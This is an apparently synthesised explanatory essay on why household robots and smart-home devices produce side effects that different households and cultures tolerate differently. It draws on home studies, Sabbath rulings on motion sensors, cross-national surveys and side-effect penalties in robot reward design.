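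The more modest claim, that families gradually use less of a device, fits the Loughborough households, where even the successful ones used only part of what they had. Goulden and Cameron also argue that companies get a limited view of the home rather than total surveillance. If so, a machine that tries to learn a family's preferences from its data will have the most information about the functions the family didn't mind.

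### Similar homes, different verdicts

Some side effects turned up almost everywhere, but people differed in whether they minded them. Machines made noise, somebody had to prepare the room or maintain the equipment, and in shared homes one person usually understood the connected devices better than the others did.

| Side effect | Someone who accepted it | Someone who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the floor before each run | A man in Lausanne put his coffee table on the sofa every time for six months | A man in Atlanta stopped using the robot after a few runs |
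| Noise from the robot | A retired woman in Lausanne liked it "making little noises" | A couple in Lausanne gave up running it at night because it woke them |
| Heating that adjusts itself | Ingrid let it run in the background | Sarah felt that it overrode her judgement and rejected it |
| A partner who controls the system | Nadia left the lights to Erik | Louise argued with Henry, and they abandoned the equipment |

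The households' backgrounds don't explain these differences well. Fink and colleagues sorted their nine homes by how much effort people put into cleaning and expected this to affect how they used the robot, but it didn't. In two households that hardly noticed dirt, the only adult was a man of about 40 with a technical background. One ran the robot every day and the other stopped using it. Two more households, both young families with small children, cleaned almost obsessively. In one, the father emptied the robot's dust bin each evening so that it was ready for the mother the next day. The other tried the robot a few times and then refused to use it.

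Fink and colleagues suggest that people who live alone can rearrange a room more easily because they need nobody's agreement. This may help explain why the man with the coffee table persisted, since he lived alone and the other man had three sons. It can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three households that adopted the robot were families with three or four children. In Loughborough, the retired couple who persevered were a greengrocer and a homemaker, while Henry, who gave up, had worked in computer sales support. Predictions of tolerance based on age, family size or occupation would have been wrong for several of these homes.

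Judgements also changed over time, mostly in the first two months. On a seven-point scale, the Lausanne participants' average rating of the robot's impact on the household fell from 4.2 just after first use to 2.8 after six months. Fink and colleagues think that people had stopped hoping the robot would change anything. People may also have stopped noticing changes that had become normal, and the rating can't show which explanation is right. Before seeing the robot, the people who later rejected it gave it an average overall rating of 5.7, compared with 4.5 among those who later adopted it. The rejecters seem to have judged the robot against the one they had imagined, rather than against their home as it was before.

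It can be hard to say whether someone has given a device up, as with the retired woman who liked the noise. At first she collected dust herself while the robot worked, because she felt bad about not helping. Before a holiday she phoned the researchers, worried that it would lack attention while she was away. Fink and colleagues class her as an occasional user but also write that she stopped using the robot completely after about three months. She still wanted to keep it, as did the households of the other three occasional users, although none of the four would have bought one.

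### Who took part

Together, these device studies cover fewer than 100 homes. An accident that happens in one home in 1,000 would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any of them. The families' patience with a broken mirror therefore doesn't show how they would respond to a fire or an injured child.

The participants were also unusually willing to live with these devices. Fink and colleagues avoided recruiting people with no interest in having a robot. In Atlanta, half of the 48 adults had graduate degrees, and participants could keep the robots, which iRobot had donated. Nine of Aagaard's 15 households came from Facebook groups for smart home enthusiasts, where only men answered the invitation. The people most likely to find a device intolerable would not have volunteered, so these studies can't show how common any objection is.

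Even in the households that took part, some people had little chance to complain. Researchers often interviewed couples or whole families together, and the Lausanne participants rated the robot in front of one another, so somebody who resented a partner's new device might have kept quiet. At least seven of the Atlanta households had a maid service and four of the Lausanne households had a cleaning service, but the researchers didn't interview the cleaners.

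The samples are also a poor test of how culture affects these reactions. The homes in Atlanta, Lausanne, Loughborough and Denmark were all in wealthy Western countries, and the researchers did not choose them to compare religions or customs. The published accounts mention a woman who feared for her Persian carpets, but they don't mention anyone keeping a robot off a carpet because people prayed on it.

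## How does the same action become harmful in another cultural setting?

Religion can change how people judge a household machine, but researchers have learned this mostly by studying households chosen for their faith. The fullest evidence concerns the Jewish Sabbath, which runs from shortly before sunset on Friday until after sunset on Saturday. During that time, Orthodox Jews do not switch electrical devices on or off. A hallway light that comes on when somebody walks past is convenient on Thursday night, but on Friday night it can put that person in breach of religious law.

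### Timers and motion sensors

Jewish religious law, known as halacha, forbids 39 kinds of work on the Sabbath, such as sowing, baking and lighting a fire. The list predates electricity, so rabbis have had to decide how it applies. According to *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, a chapter of the modern rabbinic code Peninei Halakha, switching on a bulb with a glowing filament counts as lighting a fire, which the Torah forbids. Rabbis disagree about devices without a filament, such as fans. Some apply the Torah's ban to these too, while many others apply only a lesser ban added by rabbis, which leaves more room for exceptions. Accidentally switching on a light may therefore be less serious in a home with LEDs than in one with filament bulbs.

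The prohibitions start when the Sabbath begins, and people may act beforehand even if the results come later. So a family can set a timer on Friday afternoon to turn the dining room light off at bedtime and on again for lunch. Many rabbis accept timers but not motion sensors, because a person who triggers a sensor changes the state of the world directly with their body (Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault, 2007, *Sabbath Day Home Automation*).

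Rabbi Chaim Jachter explains the full reasoning in *Triggering Outdoor Motion Sensors on Shabbat*. A person who does something permitted, such as walking home, isn't normally responsible for an unintended forbidden result unless it is bound to follow. The case is worse if the person also benefits from the result. A sensor light usually meets both conditions, because it comes on every time and makes the path easier to see.

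An argument for leniency still comes from an ancient ruling that a householder may shut the front door even though this traps a deer inside, and trapping is one of the 39 kinds of work. Two medieval Spanish rabbis disagreed about whom the ruling covered. The Rashba thought it covered a householder who knew about the deer, provided the aim was to protect the house, while the Ran thought it covered only somebody who didn't know the deer was there. A pedestrian who knows about a sensor can therefore walk past it on the Rashba's reading but not on the Ran's. Jachter reports a modern ruling that people should avoid the sensor if they can and rely on the Rashba if they can't. He describes asking his sons one Friday night to swerve out of a detector's range.

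Jachter thinks that even the Rashba might forbid triggering a light in the stairwell of an apartment building, because people often can't climb dark stairs safely and so want the light to come on. Peninei Halakha similarly permits people to walk past a security light in the street, because they have no interest in it, but tells them to disable a sensor light at their own front door. If that light is active and there is no other way in, they may crawl past to try to avoid setting it off, with their eyes closed so that they don't benefit if it comes on.

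A detector that sometimes fails to respond can cause a family less trouble than a reliable one. Practical Halacha's *Shabbat* allows people to pass such a detector because the light is not certain to come on, although they generally may not use the light if it does.

Under one common ruling, the same turn of a manual thermostat dial can be allowed at one moment and forbidden ten minutes later. A person may turn a radiator down after it has cycled off, because this only keeps it off for longer, but not while it is heating, because this would make it switch off sooner.

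Devices that sense people all the time are harder to classify. A source sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, reproduces a 2018 article about Amazon's Alexa. In the article, Rabbi Binyamin Zimmerman of the Zomet Institute, an Israeli organisation that develops technology for Sabbath use, points out that the speaker analyses every sound for its trigger word. All speech therefore sets off a function that the owner wants during the week. The article concludes that a family may not leave the speaker on during the Sabbath, even if nobody says its name. Rabbi Nachum Rabinovitch, in the same collection, is more lenient about full automation. If a system runs entirely by itself and people do nothing in particular to operate it, he sees no reason to hold them responsible, even if they enjoy the result. *Sensors The Halchos of Psik Reisha* (Stein, 2025) takes up similar questions about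 Nest thermostats and surveillance cameras.

By analogy, a robot vacuum that somebody scheduled on Friday morning would resemble a timer. One that starts whenever it detects that people have left the room would resemble a motion sensor, even though it would leave the floor equally clean.

### Appliances for the Sabbath

In *'Remember the Sabbath'* (2020), Amy Bix traces arguments of this kind through three centuries of inventions, from electric switches to kitchen appliances and elevators. Rabbis studied the devices in technical detail, and some worked with Jewish engineers on versions they considered acceptable. Large manufacturers later made such versions too. According to 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode*, the Sabbath setting on a General Electric refrigerator turns off the interior lights, displays, alarms, and ice and water dispensers. Opening the door then triggers nothing, not even the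 extra cooling that would normally make up for the lost cold air. The company introduced the mode in 2000 and later offered it on more than 150 ovens, ranges and other cooking appliances.

So a maker can build at least some religious rules into a product before it enters any home, partly because rabbis publish their rulings and everyone knows when the Sabbath starts. But the rulings conflict. For example, rabbis hold three positions on elevators that stop at every floor on the Sabbath so that nobody has to press a button. The strictest forbid them, partly because a passenger's weight makes the motor use more electricity. Others allow people to ride up but not down, since on the way down the extra weight helps to generate electricity. A third group allows both directions because the rider has no interest in what the motor does. Bix found that because prominent rabbis often disagreed, families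 could decide for themselves what counted as authentic devotion.

Some of the disagreement is about social effects more than circuits. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, one of the main authorities on electricity, saw no technical ground for forbidding people to connect a telephone. He still advised against permitting it except in great need, because the public might conclude that they could switch lights on and off as well. Jerome Chanes, who writes about Jewish history, argues that the electricity debate was more about the sociology of religion and the history of community than about science. If so, an engineer can't work out the rule from what a device does, because part of the concern is how other people will behave once they see it in use.

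### Families who gave up control

Woodruff and her colleagues visited 20 American homes in December 2005 and May 2006 to learn what it was like to live with this technology. They interviewed 29 people, 13 of them women. Most of the families were Modern Orthodox, a few belonged to stricter or less strict groups, and several had used automation for decades. Nine homes used simple timers, and six used X10, which sends signals to devices over the household wiring. The other five had an expensive system, designed for Orthodox homes, that generates a schedule from the Jewish calendar.

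One of these five was a house with 11 bedrooms, where the system sent about 5,500 on and off signals to 175 devices during a three-day holiday. Yet the families described the Sabbath as a day for leaving the world unchanged. One man, Luke, hoped to end it having left "as light a footprint as possible on the earth". He saw no conflict between this and his timers, because the sun kept moving and the flowers opened while God rested after the creation. In his view, the timers were carrying out rules he had set before the day began. He cared far less about how many changes happened in the house than about whether he had made them during the Sabbath.

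The families also valued being unable to intervene. Once the Sabbath began, they could not correct a light that went off too early, and most tried to accept it calmly. "If it works it works, and if it doesn't that's what God wants it," Nathan said. Leah, who had not grown up with the custom, found it difficult at first but came to see it as a lesson in living with what one has. In the English heating trial, by contrast, Sarah rejected a system because it overrode her judgement. A designer who generalised from her complaint might add an override button to every room, which would bring back a temptation that the Sabbath-observing families were glad to be without.

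The comparison has limits. Nathan and Leah lost control for about 25 hours, on a schedule their households had approved, whereas Sarah's heating could override her on any day. Even among the Orthodox families, almost all said they wouldn't have bought the automation without a religious reason. The researchers also recruited partly through the developer of the expensive system, who was likely to know satisfied customers, and almost all the interviewees were adults.

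This matters because the systems influenced people who hadn't set them. Some parents used a light going off in the recreation room to tell their children it was bedtime. Daniel described lights that would dim from about ten o'clock so that dinner guests would realize by eleven that it was time to leave. He thought this was kinder than asking them, but the study doesn't report what the guests thought.

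### A light in a shared hallway

Gordon and Dena Coleman spent weekends at a holiday flat in Bournemouth, England. In September 2008 the company that managed the block replaced lights that stayed on 24 hours a day with motion-activated ones to save electricity. The old lights had caused the Colemans no trouble. The new ones came on whenever they left their flat, so from Friday night to Saturday evening they felt unable to go in or out, or to invite Orthodox friends to stay.

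The Jewish Chronicle reports that when the couple bought the flat, they were assured that the block had no devices that would cause problems for observant Jews. They proposed an override switch and offered to pay for it and any extra electricity. According to their court claim, the company's chairman replied that changing the controls would "set an unacceptable precedent". The Colemans taped over the sensors for a few weekends, until they were asked by letter not to interfere with the lights. In March 2009 they filed a claim for religious discrimination and breach of their lease. If they had won, the other 35 owners would have been liable for court costs, according to an earlier Jewish Chronicle report, *Couple sue neighbours over Shabbat lights*.

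The dispute then moved towards a settlement. At the management company's annual meeting, residents voted to let the Colemans install an override switch in the corridor. The couple's solicitors called this "the cheap and simple solution" they had wanted all along. The directors still had to confirm it and agree on terms for ending the case.

Giles Peaker, a housing solicitor, doubted that the Colemans' human rights argument would succeed. But in Nearly Legal's *Martin Creed is not kosher* (2009), he also wrote that their proposal was hard to call unreasonable, and that majority rule in such companies can make life very difficult for individuals. A reader of the blog predicted that a court would point to other Jews who had no problem with such lights. Some Jews do accept them, but that wouldn't make the Colemans eccentric. Their hallway resembles the stairwell, where Jachter considers a light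 harder to excuse than one in the street.

Similar disputes in New Jersey ended in much the same way. The Forward's *New Jersey condo to resume Shabbat elevator service after settling with residents* reports that dozens of residents of a 32-storey building sued after its board turned off the elevators' Sabbath setting and barred staff from pressing the buttons for them. The board agreed to restore the service. In a Lakewood retirement community, a pedestrian gate that opened only with an electronic card kept a resident from walking to synagogue. The Jerusalem Post's *Lakewood community to unlock electronic gate on Shabbat for observant Jews* describes a deal, announced by the state's attorney general, to leave the gate unlocked on the Sabbath and holidays.

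In all three places, the remedy involved an ordinary switch or setting and didn't require a machine with a better understanding of religion. The people in charge agreed to use the remedy only after somebody objected and went to court or to the state.

### Smart speakers at Chinese festivals

The calendar can also affect what people want from a machine where no religious law applies. *The "Domestication" of Technology in Globalization* (Mo, Wu and Mo, 2026) studied 12 middle-class Chinese families in large cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. The families had used Amazon Echo or Google Nest products for more than six months. Over eight months, the researchers interviewed and observed them and collected records of use.

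During the Spring Festival and other important occasions, some families unplugged their devices so that relatives would pay attention to one another, a practice Mo and colleagues call "digital silence". A speaker's answer to a question may be useful at an ordinary dinner, but at a reunion dinner it could interrupt the conversation that relatives have travelled home for.

The families also kept devices in the living room and treated bedrooms as private. They tended to draw the boundary of privacy around the family as a whole, so they would accept monitoring that made the household safer but not monitoring of intimate matters within it. Because the smart speakers had trouble with dialects, families simplified their commands, moved the devices, or had particular people operate them. Having particular people operate the devices solves the recognition problem but could leave a grandparent who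 speaks only a dialect dependent on a younger relative. Mo and colleagues don't say whether anyone minded this arrangement.

Mo and colleagues call the overall pattern "selective modernity", meaning that families adopt technology they consider superior while preserving the traditions that matter most to them. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. They report that 92% of families customised the interface, which fits 11 of the 12 households. No whole number of households out of 12 gives their other figures, which are 85% for device placement, 78% for changes at festivals and 88% for language changes. The abstract describes all 12 families as multi-generational, while the methods section includes nuclear families and young couples. The paper also quotes no family members, so readers can't check how the families explained what they did.

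The researchers also didn't study any American families, although they attribute the changes to a mismatch between American design and Chinese culture. Some of the same behaviour turns up in the United States. Several of the Orthodox families said a day without phones and computers brought them closer together, and many nonreligious parents ban devices from the dinner table. The study describes some things families may do with a speaker, but it can't show how common they are or how much Chinese culture contributes to them.

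### Jobs that people want to keep

People may also object to a machine because it does something they think a person should do. In *Re-Placing Faith*, Wyche, Aoki and Grinter (2008) interviewed 16 members of very large churches in Atlanta and the adults in ten middle-class Christian households in Nairobi. In both cities, people tried to avoid films, music and websites that conflicted with their faith. The Americans often used technology to help. One young man, for example, had installed a program that tracked the websites he visited.

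The researchers assumed that Kenyan parents would want something similar. They sketched one system that let a parent approve each programme before the children could watch it, and another that let people rate programmes for morality by text message. When interviewed about these ideas, the parents made clear that they wanted their children to learn to judge programmes for themselves, and didn't want to control each one. One mother said that her children already switched the television off when wrestling came on. In these parents' eyes, a filter that blocked every bad programme might still do harm, because it would remove the child's reason to practise judging.

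The two groups differed in more than nationality, so comparing them doesn't establish that Americans trust software and Kenyans trust people. All the Atlanta participants had internet access at home and none of the Nairobi participants did, so the Americans had far more material to avoid. The Kenyans were all raising school-age children, whereas the Americans ranged from recent graduates to retired people. The young man's program also monitored an adult who had chosen it. American parents might well have agreed with the Kenyan parents if the researchers had discussed the same sketches with them.

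Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Robots for Ageing Societies* contrasts a Western fear of robot uprisings with a friendlier attitude in Japanese popular culture. If that attitude decided what people accept, Japanese care homes should be among the easiest places to introduce robots. James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) examines what happened when engineers and officials tried. Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran a large national project on care robots, and seven months in a care home where staff tried a lifting robot called Hug, a robot seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper.

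Hug seemed most likely to succeed because more than 80% of the care workers reported back pain. But Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that the workers rejected it, perhaps more firmly than they rejected either of the others. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage". The resident would end up in the same chair either way, and the engineers saw the robot as removing a physical burden. But the workers saw contact with the resident as part of the care, and the robot removed that too.

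Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, and Wright found that this work tended to displace time spent talking with residents. The workers did not object to technology in general. They used iPads for their records, and the home later bought robot vacuums because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

This is good evidence against the idea that Japanese people readily accept robots of any kind, but it comes from only one home. It also doesn't show that the workers objected because they were Japanese. Nurses in other countries might dislike the same machine, and residents who feel embarrassed when a person lifts them might prefer it.

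### What differs between the cases

Each pair in the table involves much the same physical action or service. The differences vary in size, and several can apply at once.

| What differs | Acceptable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| The object's meaning | A robot cleans the floor of a care home | A robot lifts a resident of the home |
| The timing | Someone turns on a lamp on Friday afternoon | The same person turns it on that night |
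| Who caused the change | A timer turns on the hallway light | A resident's movement turns it on |
| Who saw or heard it | A hearing aid amplifies a voice for its wearer | A microphone amplifies a voice for a roomful of people |
| Who was entitled to act | A family covers the motion sensors in its own house | The Colemans cover the sensors in a shared hallway |

Peninei Halakha allows a hearing aid on the Sabbath if it was switched on beforehand, but forbids a microphone even then, although both use electricity to make a voice louder. One of several reasons is that listeners may think somebody switched the microphone on during the Sabbath. A hearing aid doesn't give other people that impression because only the wearer hears its output.

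Whether an effect is harmful can depend on who causes it as well as on the mechanism. If a family forgets to disable its refrigerator light before the Sabbath, the code suggests offering food to a non-Jewish neighbour, who may then open the door for their own benefit. The light comes on as it would have for the family, but no one has broken the Sabbath because the neighbour isn't bound by it.

The British anthropologist Mary Douglas offered one idea that covers such cases. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she took up an old definition of dirt as "matter out of place". Shoes are not dirty in themselves, she wrote, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. Calling something dirt therefore relies on a system that assigns things to their places, and these systems differ between societies. This explains well how a robot vacuum can dirty a prayer rug by driving onto it from the bathroom, even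 if it leaves no mark. It also fits what Leah, one of the Orthodox interviewees, says when a child starts to play with a laptop on the Sabbath. She calls the laptop *muktzah*, something that people don't touch because it doesn't belong to the day.

The idea works less well for the hallway in Bournemouth. Nothing in the hallway was out of place, and a timer could have turned the light on at eight o'clock on a Friday evening without offence. The Colemans objected to how the light came on. One could stretch "place" to cover the cause of an event and the duties of the person who caused it, but then the definition would mean little more than that people object when somebody breaks their rules, and it would no longer help anyone predict what those rules are.

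## Does a person's country predict what they will tolerate?

A maker can't know a family's rules before delivery, but it knows which country it is shipping to. If people in one country mostly agreed with each other about side effects and disagreed with people elsewhere, the maker could write one set of penalties per country instead of finding out what each home wants, which is harder. Researchers have compared countries for about two decades, mostly through surveys about robots and connected devices. Their results give a rough idea of how closely people's disagreements follow national borders.

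### A robot at home in Seoul, Istanbul and Indiana

Lee and Šabanović (2014), in *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use*, surveyed 73 people in South Korea, 46 in Turkey and 99 in the United States. They asked how much people would want a robot's help in various places, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). For the home, the Koreans averaged 4.01, the Turks 3.76 and the Americans 2.78. The Americans were also less keen on robots in hotels, schools and hospitals, though they found them appropriate in factories.

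On average, the Koreans wanted the home robot much more than the Americans did, by about 1.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Korean will want the robot more than a randomly chosen American about 79 times in 100. But country accounts for only about 20% of the variation in answers across the three groups, and the rest is disagreement among people from the same country.

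Some of that 20% may have little to do with nationality. Lee and Šabanović recruited respondents by word of mouth. All the Koreans lived in Seoul, all the Turks lived in Istanbul, and 70 of the Americans lived in Bloomington, Indiana, so the survey partly compares two very large cities with a university town. Lee and Šabanović acknowledge that the respondents, who were highly educated, don't represent their countries, although they may resemble the first people to buy such robots.

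The survey also tested two popular explanations for national differences. Religious affiliation showed no correlation with the kind of robot people preferred, and knowing a friendly fictional robot such as Astro Boy had at most a weak link with wanting one at home. People who thought a robot should know how to bow, and to whom, were more willing to have one at home, with a stronger correlation of about 0.42 (1 would be a perfect match). Lee and Šabanović infer that everyday social norms matter more than broad beliefs. But they calculated this correlation across all three countries together, and the Koreans scored high on both questions while the Americans scored low on both. The correlation could therefore come largely from the gap between the countries, in which case it would be little help in predicting which Koreans or which Americans want a robot.

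In all three countries, people most often wanted a robot with partial autonomy that still depended on their instructions. Only 15% of the Koreans, 13% of the Americans and 11% of the Turks wanted full autonomy. This agreement may be more useful to a maker than the differences between countries, since a robot that waits for instructions has fewer chances to cause unexpected side effects.

### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

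The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* cites figures from this survey and generalises that "Asians tend to embrace robots and view them as useful". The survey's Turkish answers already fit poorly with a contrast between East Asia and everyone else, and a newer comparison suggests the opposite of that generalisation.

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a seven-point scale, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44. The difference is barely statistically significant and amounts to about 0.2 standard deviations. Country explains about 1% of the variation in acceptance. A randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen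 Japanese person about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the countries did not differ.

The robot in the picture works in public places, where anyone who dislikes it can walk past, and it won't handle their belongings at home. The study is still useful because it covers bystanders who are near a robot they didn't choose, a group most surveys leave out.

The two groups differed more on emotional threat, where the Japanese averaged 3.19 and the Germans 2.38. Country explains about 7% of the variation in those scores. But the Japanese answers were nearer the middle of the scale on nearly every item, whether the item was favourable or unfavourable to the robot. If Japanese respondents are more reluctant to choose extreme answers, that alone would make them look both less accepting and more threatened.

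Zeng and colleagues also examined which factors were linked to acceptance in each country. Social norms mattered equally in both. Germans who found the robot useful and interesting accepted it more and those who felt anger accepted it less, whereas in Japan acceptance depended more on trust and fear. These causes are tentative because the team inferred them statistically from answers given at a single time and assumed from the start that acceptance was the result of the other factors. If they hold up, knowing the country might help a company explain its robot to customers there, but it would be of little use in predicting whether a particular customer accepts it.

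### Smart homes in four countries

Privacy surveys bear more directly on the side effects of devices that people already own. *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything* (Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants in Mexico were more likely to be comfortable with smart devices and more likely to take precautions around them. It is hard to tell from this how large a penalty for side effects a maker should set in devices sold in Mexico. The comfort suggests a small penalty and the precautions suggest a larger one, though people may feel comfortable because they have taken precautions.

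The same participants' concerns depended on whether they were at home or visiting someone else. They were generally more concerned about devices in their own homes, but video cameras worried them more in other people's homes, especially cameras they hadn't known about. Circumstances also mattered within a single country. Frik, Zhan and colleagues surveyed 761 people in the United States about situations such as domestic work, shared housing and an overnight visit to a friend, varying who received information about a bystander and why. Both the recipient and the purpose affected what people thought acceptable.

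Despres and colleagues also found that participants in Germany had an average of 3.9 types of smart device at home, compared with just over five in the other countries. With so many participants, this gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the team describes the effect as minimal. The German participants were also unusual because they had to take the survey in English or Spanish.

| Survey | What people answered | Averages | Variation explained by country |
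|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Šabanović | How far they want a robot's help at home (1 to 5) | South Korea 4.01, Turkey 3.76, US 2.78 | about 20% |
| Despres and colleagues | Types of smart device at home | Germany 3.9, the others just over 5 | about 5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Whether they accept cleaning robots in their city (1 to 7) | Germany 5.74, Japan 5.44 | about 1% |

The last column is calculated from the averages, spreads and test statistics that the three teams published. The questions differ too much for a fair ranking, but in each case most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

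Laws do differ between countries. Despres and colleagues mention two earlier surveys that linked people's comfort with connected devices, or their willingness to adopt them, to the legal protection they expected. Makers already work to national rules too. Shijing He (2025), in *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams*, interviewed 27 people who develop and sell such products, and they emphasised compliance with Chinese data law. A maker therefore has good reason to adjust its recording rules by country, but a family may still object to a recording that the law allows.

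### What 50 studies add up to

Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of how culture affects people's dealings with social robots and found no simple pattern. They describe Japan's supposed "robot mania" as far from established. In one study of 467 people from seven national groups, the Americans had the most favourable attitudes. Members of an online community for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, were more favourable than people who didn't own one, beyond any effect of nationality. In a comparison of French and Japanese participants, how long people had been exposed to robots accounted for an apparent national difference.

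Countries in the same region can differ as well. British psychology students were less willing than Italian ones to use a robot in their future work, even though they trusted it more. Older people in Austria and Israel, by contrast, accepted assistive robots equally. Within Qatar, a study found that Arabic speakers responded more warmly than English speakers to a robot that apologised before admitting it didn't know something.

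Lim and colleagues criticize the quality of this research. Sample sizes run from one person to about 27,000, and many studies are too small to detect a moderate effect. Some researchers showed people silhouettes or photographs, while others put them in a room with a humanoid robot. Measures vary so much that the reviewers didn't think they could combine the results statistically. The theory is also weak, because most studies rely on a single contrast between individualist and collectivist nations, using the United States and Japan to represent West and East.

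The reviewers still think designers should take culture seriously, and that people respond better to robots that communicate in familiar ways. They also suggest a robot that only helps with physical tasks may not need to be programmed for a particular culture, because people will learn to interpret its behavior. That may be true of its gestures, but it is less convincing for side effects. A family that keeps the Sabbath will not come to accept a motion-activated light by learning how the sensor works.

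### What people say and what they do

These comparisons all measured whether people wanted, accepted or trusted a machine, not how severe a side effect they would tolerate. Someone can want a robot very much and still be furious when it scratches the table. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, by contrast, have surveyed people about side effects directly.

Most respondents had also never lived with the machine they were judging. In Lausanne, people who later rejected a robot vacuum had rated it more highly beforehand than those who went on to use it, so a survey taken before delivery would have wrongly predicted which households would use it.

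A small experiment in the review by Lim and colleagues shows a similar gap between people's preferences and their reactions. Twelve German and 12 Arab participants positioned robots and themselves for an imaginary conversation, and the Arab participants chose shorter distances, as the researchers had predicted. The same people then talked with robots that stood at each group's preferred distance, and the researchers found no strong evidence that either group liked its own distance better. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest preference, but the results gave designers little evidence that setting a robot's distance by nationality would please users more.

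Reports about real devices have problems too. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), a study of smart home assistants in China, acknowledges that people may misremember what they did or say they care about privacy but act otherwise, and that their boundaries shift as they get used to a device. GFU's *Binary hearts* (2025), a survey by a trade body and a consultancy, covered about 4,200 owners of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. But it asked about matters such as whether the robot feels like a member of the family, and affection is a poor predictor of how much damage an owner will tolerate. A survey of owners would also miss anyone who had already got rid of their robot.

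A better test would put the same machine in ordinary homes in several countries and record what people corrected, tolerated and switched off. *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users*, by Montalván, Shin and colleagues, takes a step in this direction by comparing how newcomers in two countries adapt to robots.

### Average households and actual ones

Suppose somebody had run that test and found a real difference between two countries. The robot from the first example chooses between a short route across a rug and a longer one around it, and a household prefers the detour if it gives each dirty square a weight of more than 1.5 points. Here are the weights for ten invented households from each country.

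| | Weights of the ten households | Average | Prefer the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Country B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 7 |

If the maker sets each country's robots to that country's average weight, robots in country A cross the rug and robots in country B go around it. This suits six households in A and seven in B, so the other seven of the 20 get a robot that does the wrong thing. The worst case is the household in A with a weight of 3, which cares more about its rug than the average household in B does but gets a robot that drives across it because the robot follows country A's average.

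Country explains about 13% of the variation in these weights, more than in the German and Japanese survey and less than in the Korean, Turkish and American one. The country averages are sound, but an average predicts an individual's weights well only when the people in the group are alike.

### Which culture?

Another objection is that these studies measure the wrong thing. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri argue that robotics researchers mostly treat culture as nationality, which ignores subcultures, hides detail within a culture, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. The Colemans, who couldn't use their own hallway on the Sabbath, illustrate the problem with ignoring subcultures. A penalty tuned to the average English household would have helped them no more than one tuned to the whole world.

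Outside robotics, scholars have never agreed on one definition of culture. Some mean a pattern of ideas and behaviour that people pass on. Others mean the objects a group makes, membership of the group, or its members' continuing process of working out what things mean. Still others focus on whose power a culture serves. An engineer with a rug problem would look at something different under each definition. The objects matter if the rug is used for prayer, the process matters if the family is still arguing about it, and power matters if the person who scrubs the rug has no say.

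Ornelas and colleagues want researchers to treat culture as something that emerges from interaction. In a 2014 paper on "culturally robust" robots, Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee likewise treated culture as something that people and robots keep shaping together. This fits what domestication researchers have seen in homes. But it also makes culture much harder to include in a penalty before the robot leaves the factory, because on this view part of the culture doesn't exist until the robot has been in the home for a while.

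Researchers still group people by nationality largely because it is easy to record, but they don't always group by nationality alone. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, published in 2026, compares English-speaking caregivers in the United States with Spanish-speaking caregivers in Mexico and Chile. A difference between those groups might come from language, customs or how each country pays for health care, and a maker would need to know which before deciding where else the result applies.

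### Is a rough guess better than none?

One can accept all of this and still defend national settings, because a robot needs a starting weight before it has any information about the family. In the invented example, the average across both countries is 1.7, so every robot would go around the rug under a single worldwide setting. That suits 11 households out of 20, while the two national settings suit 13. A maker that rejects national averages as stereotypes still has to choose a number, which may reflect its own engineers' preferences.

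The argument is sound, but national settings help only if the countries' averages fall on opposite sides of the point where the robot changes its route. If country A's average had been 1.6, the national settings would have produced the same behaviour as the worldwide one. Germany and Japan may be like this, since both groups were well on the accepting side of the scale. The benefit also depends on measuring people's tolerance of what robots do, and so far researchers have measured attitudes to robots far more often.

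The review by Lim and colleagues suggests that owning a robot or having spent time around one can matter more than nationality, and Despres and colleagues found that being a host or a guest changes what worries people. Roles also matter within a single country. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* (2025) describes a survey in Japan that asked older adults, families, caregivers and developers about home-care robots. Willingness depended partly on openness to robots among both users and developers, but the other influences differed between the two groups. A maker could ask about experience and roles during setup, which would take a minute or two.

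Some researchers have given robots cultural starting assumptions that the robots revise once they meet the person. A national average is easier to defend as a starting assumption, because the household with a weight of 3 gets the wrong route only until the robot corrects it. If the maker fixes the average permanently, the robot dirties that household's rug on every run.

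## Can one side-effect penalty be written for every home?

If a maker can penalise change itself, it doesn't have to guess what people in each country value. A robot that leaves a home much as it found it should offend few people, whatever they believe. Impact measures are based on this idea, and they are the strongest argument for central specification, in which the maker, a standard or a law fixes the penalties before the machine enters any home. Such a robot would be careful from its first run, including around guests and cleaners who never get to correct it, and a laboratory could test its penalty once for everybody.

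Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out how such a penalty could work. They think it unclear how well a machine could learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from people's feedback, and expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable. The penalty must still let the robot do its job, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. So they subtract the size of the change from the task reward:

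total reward = r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

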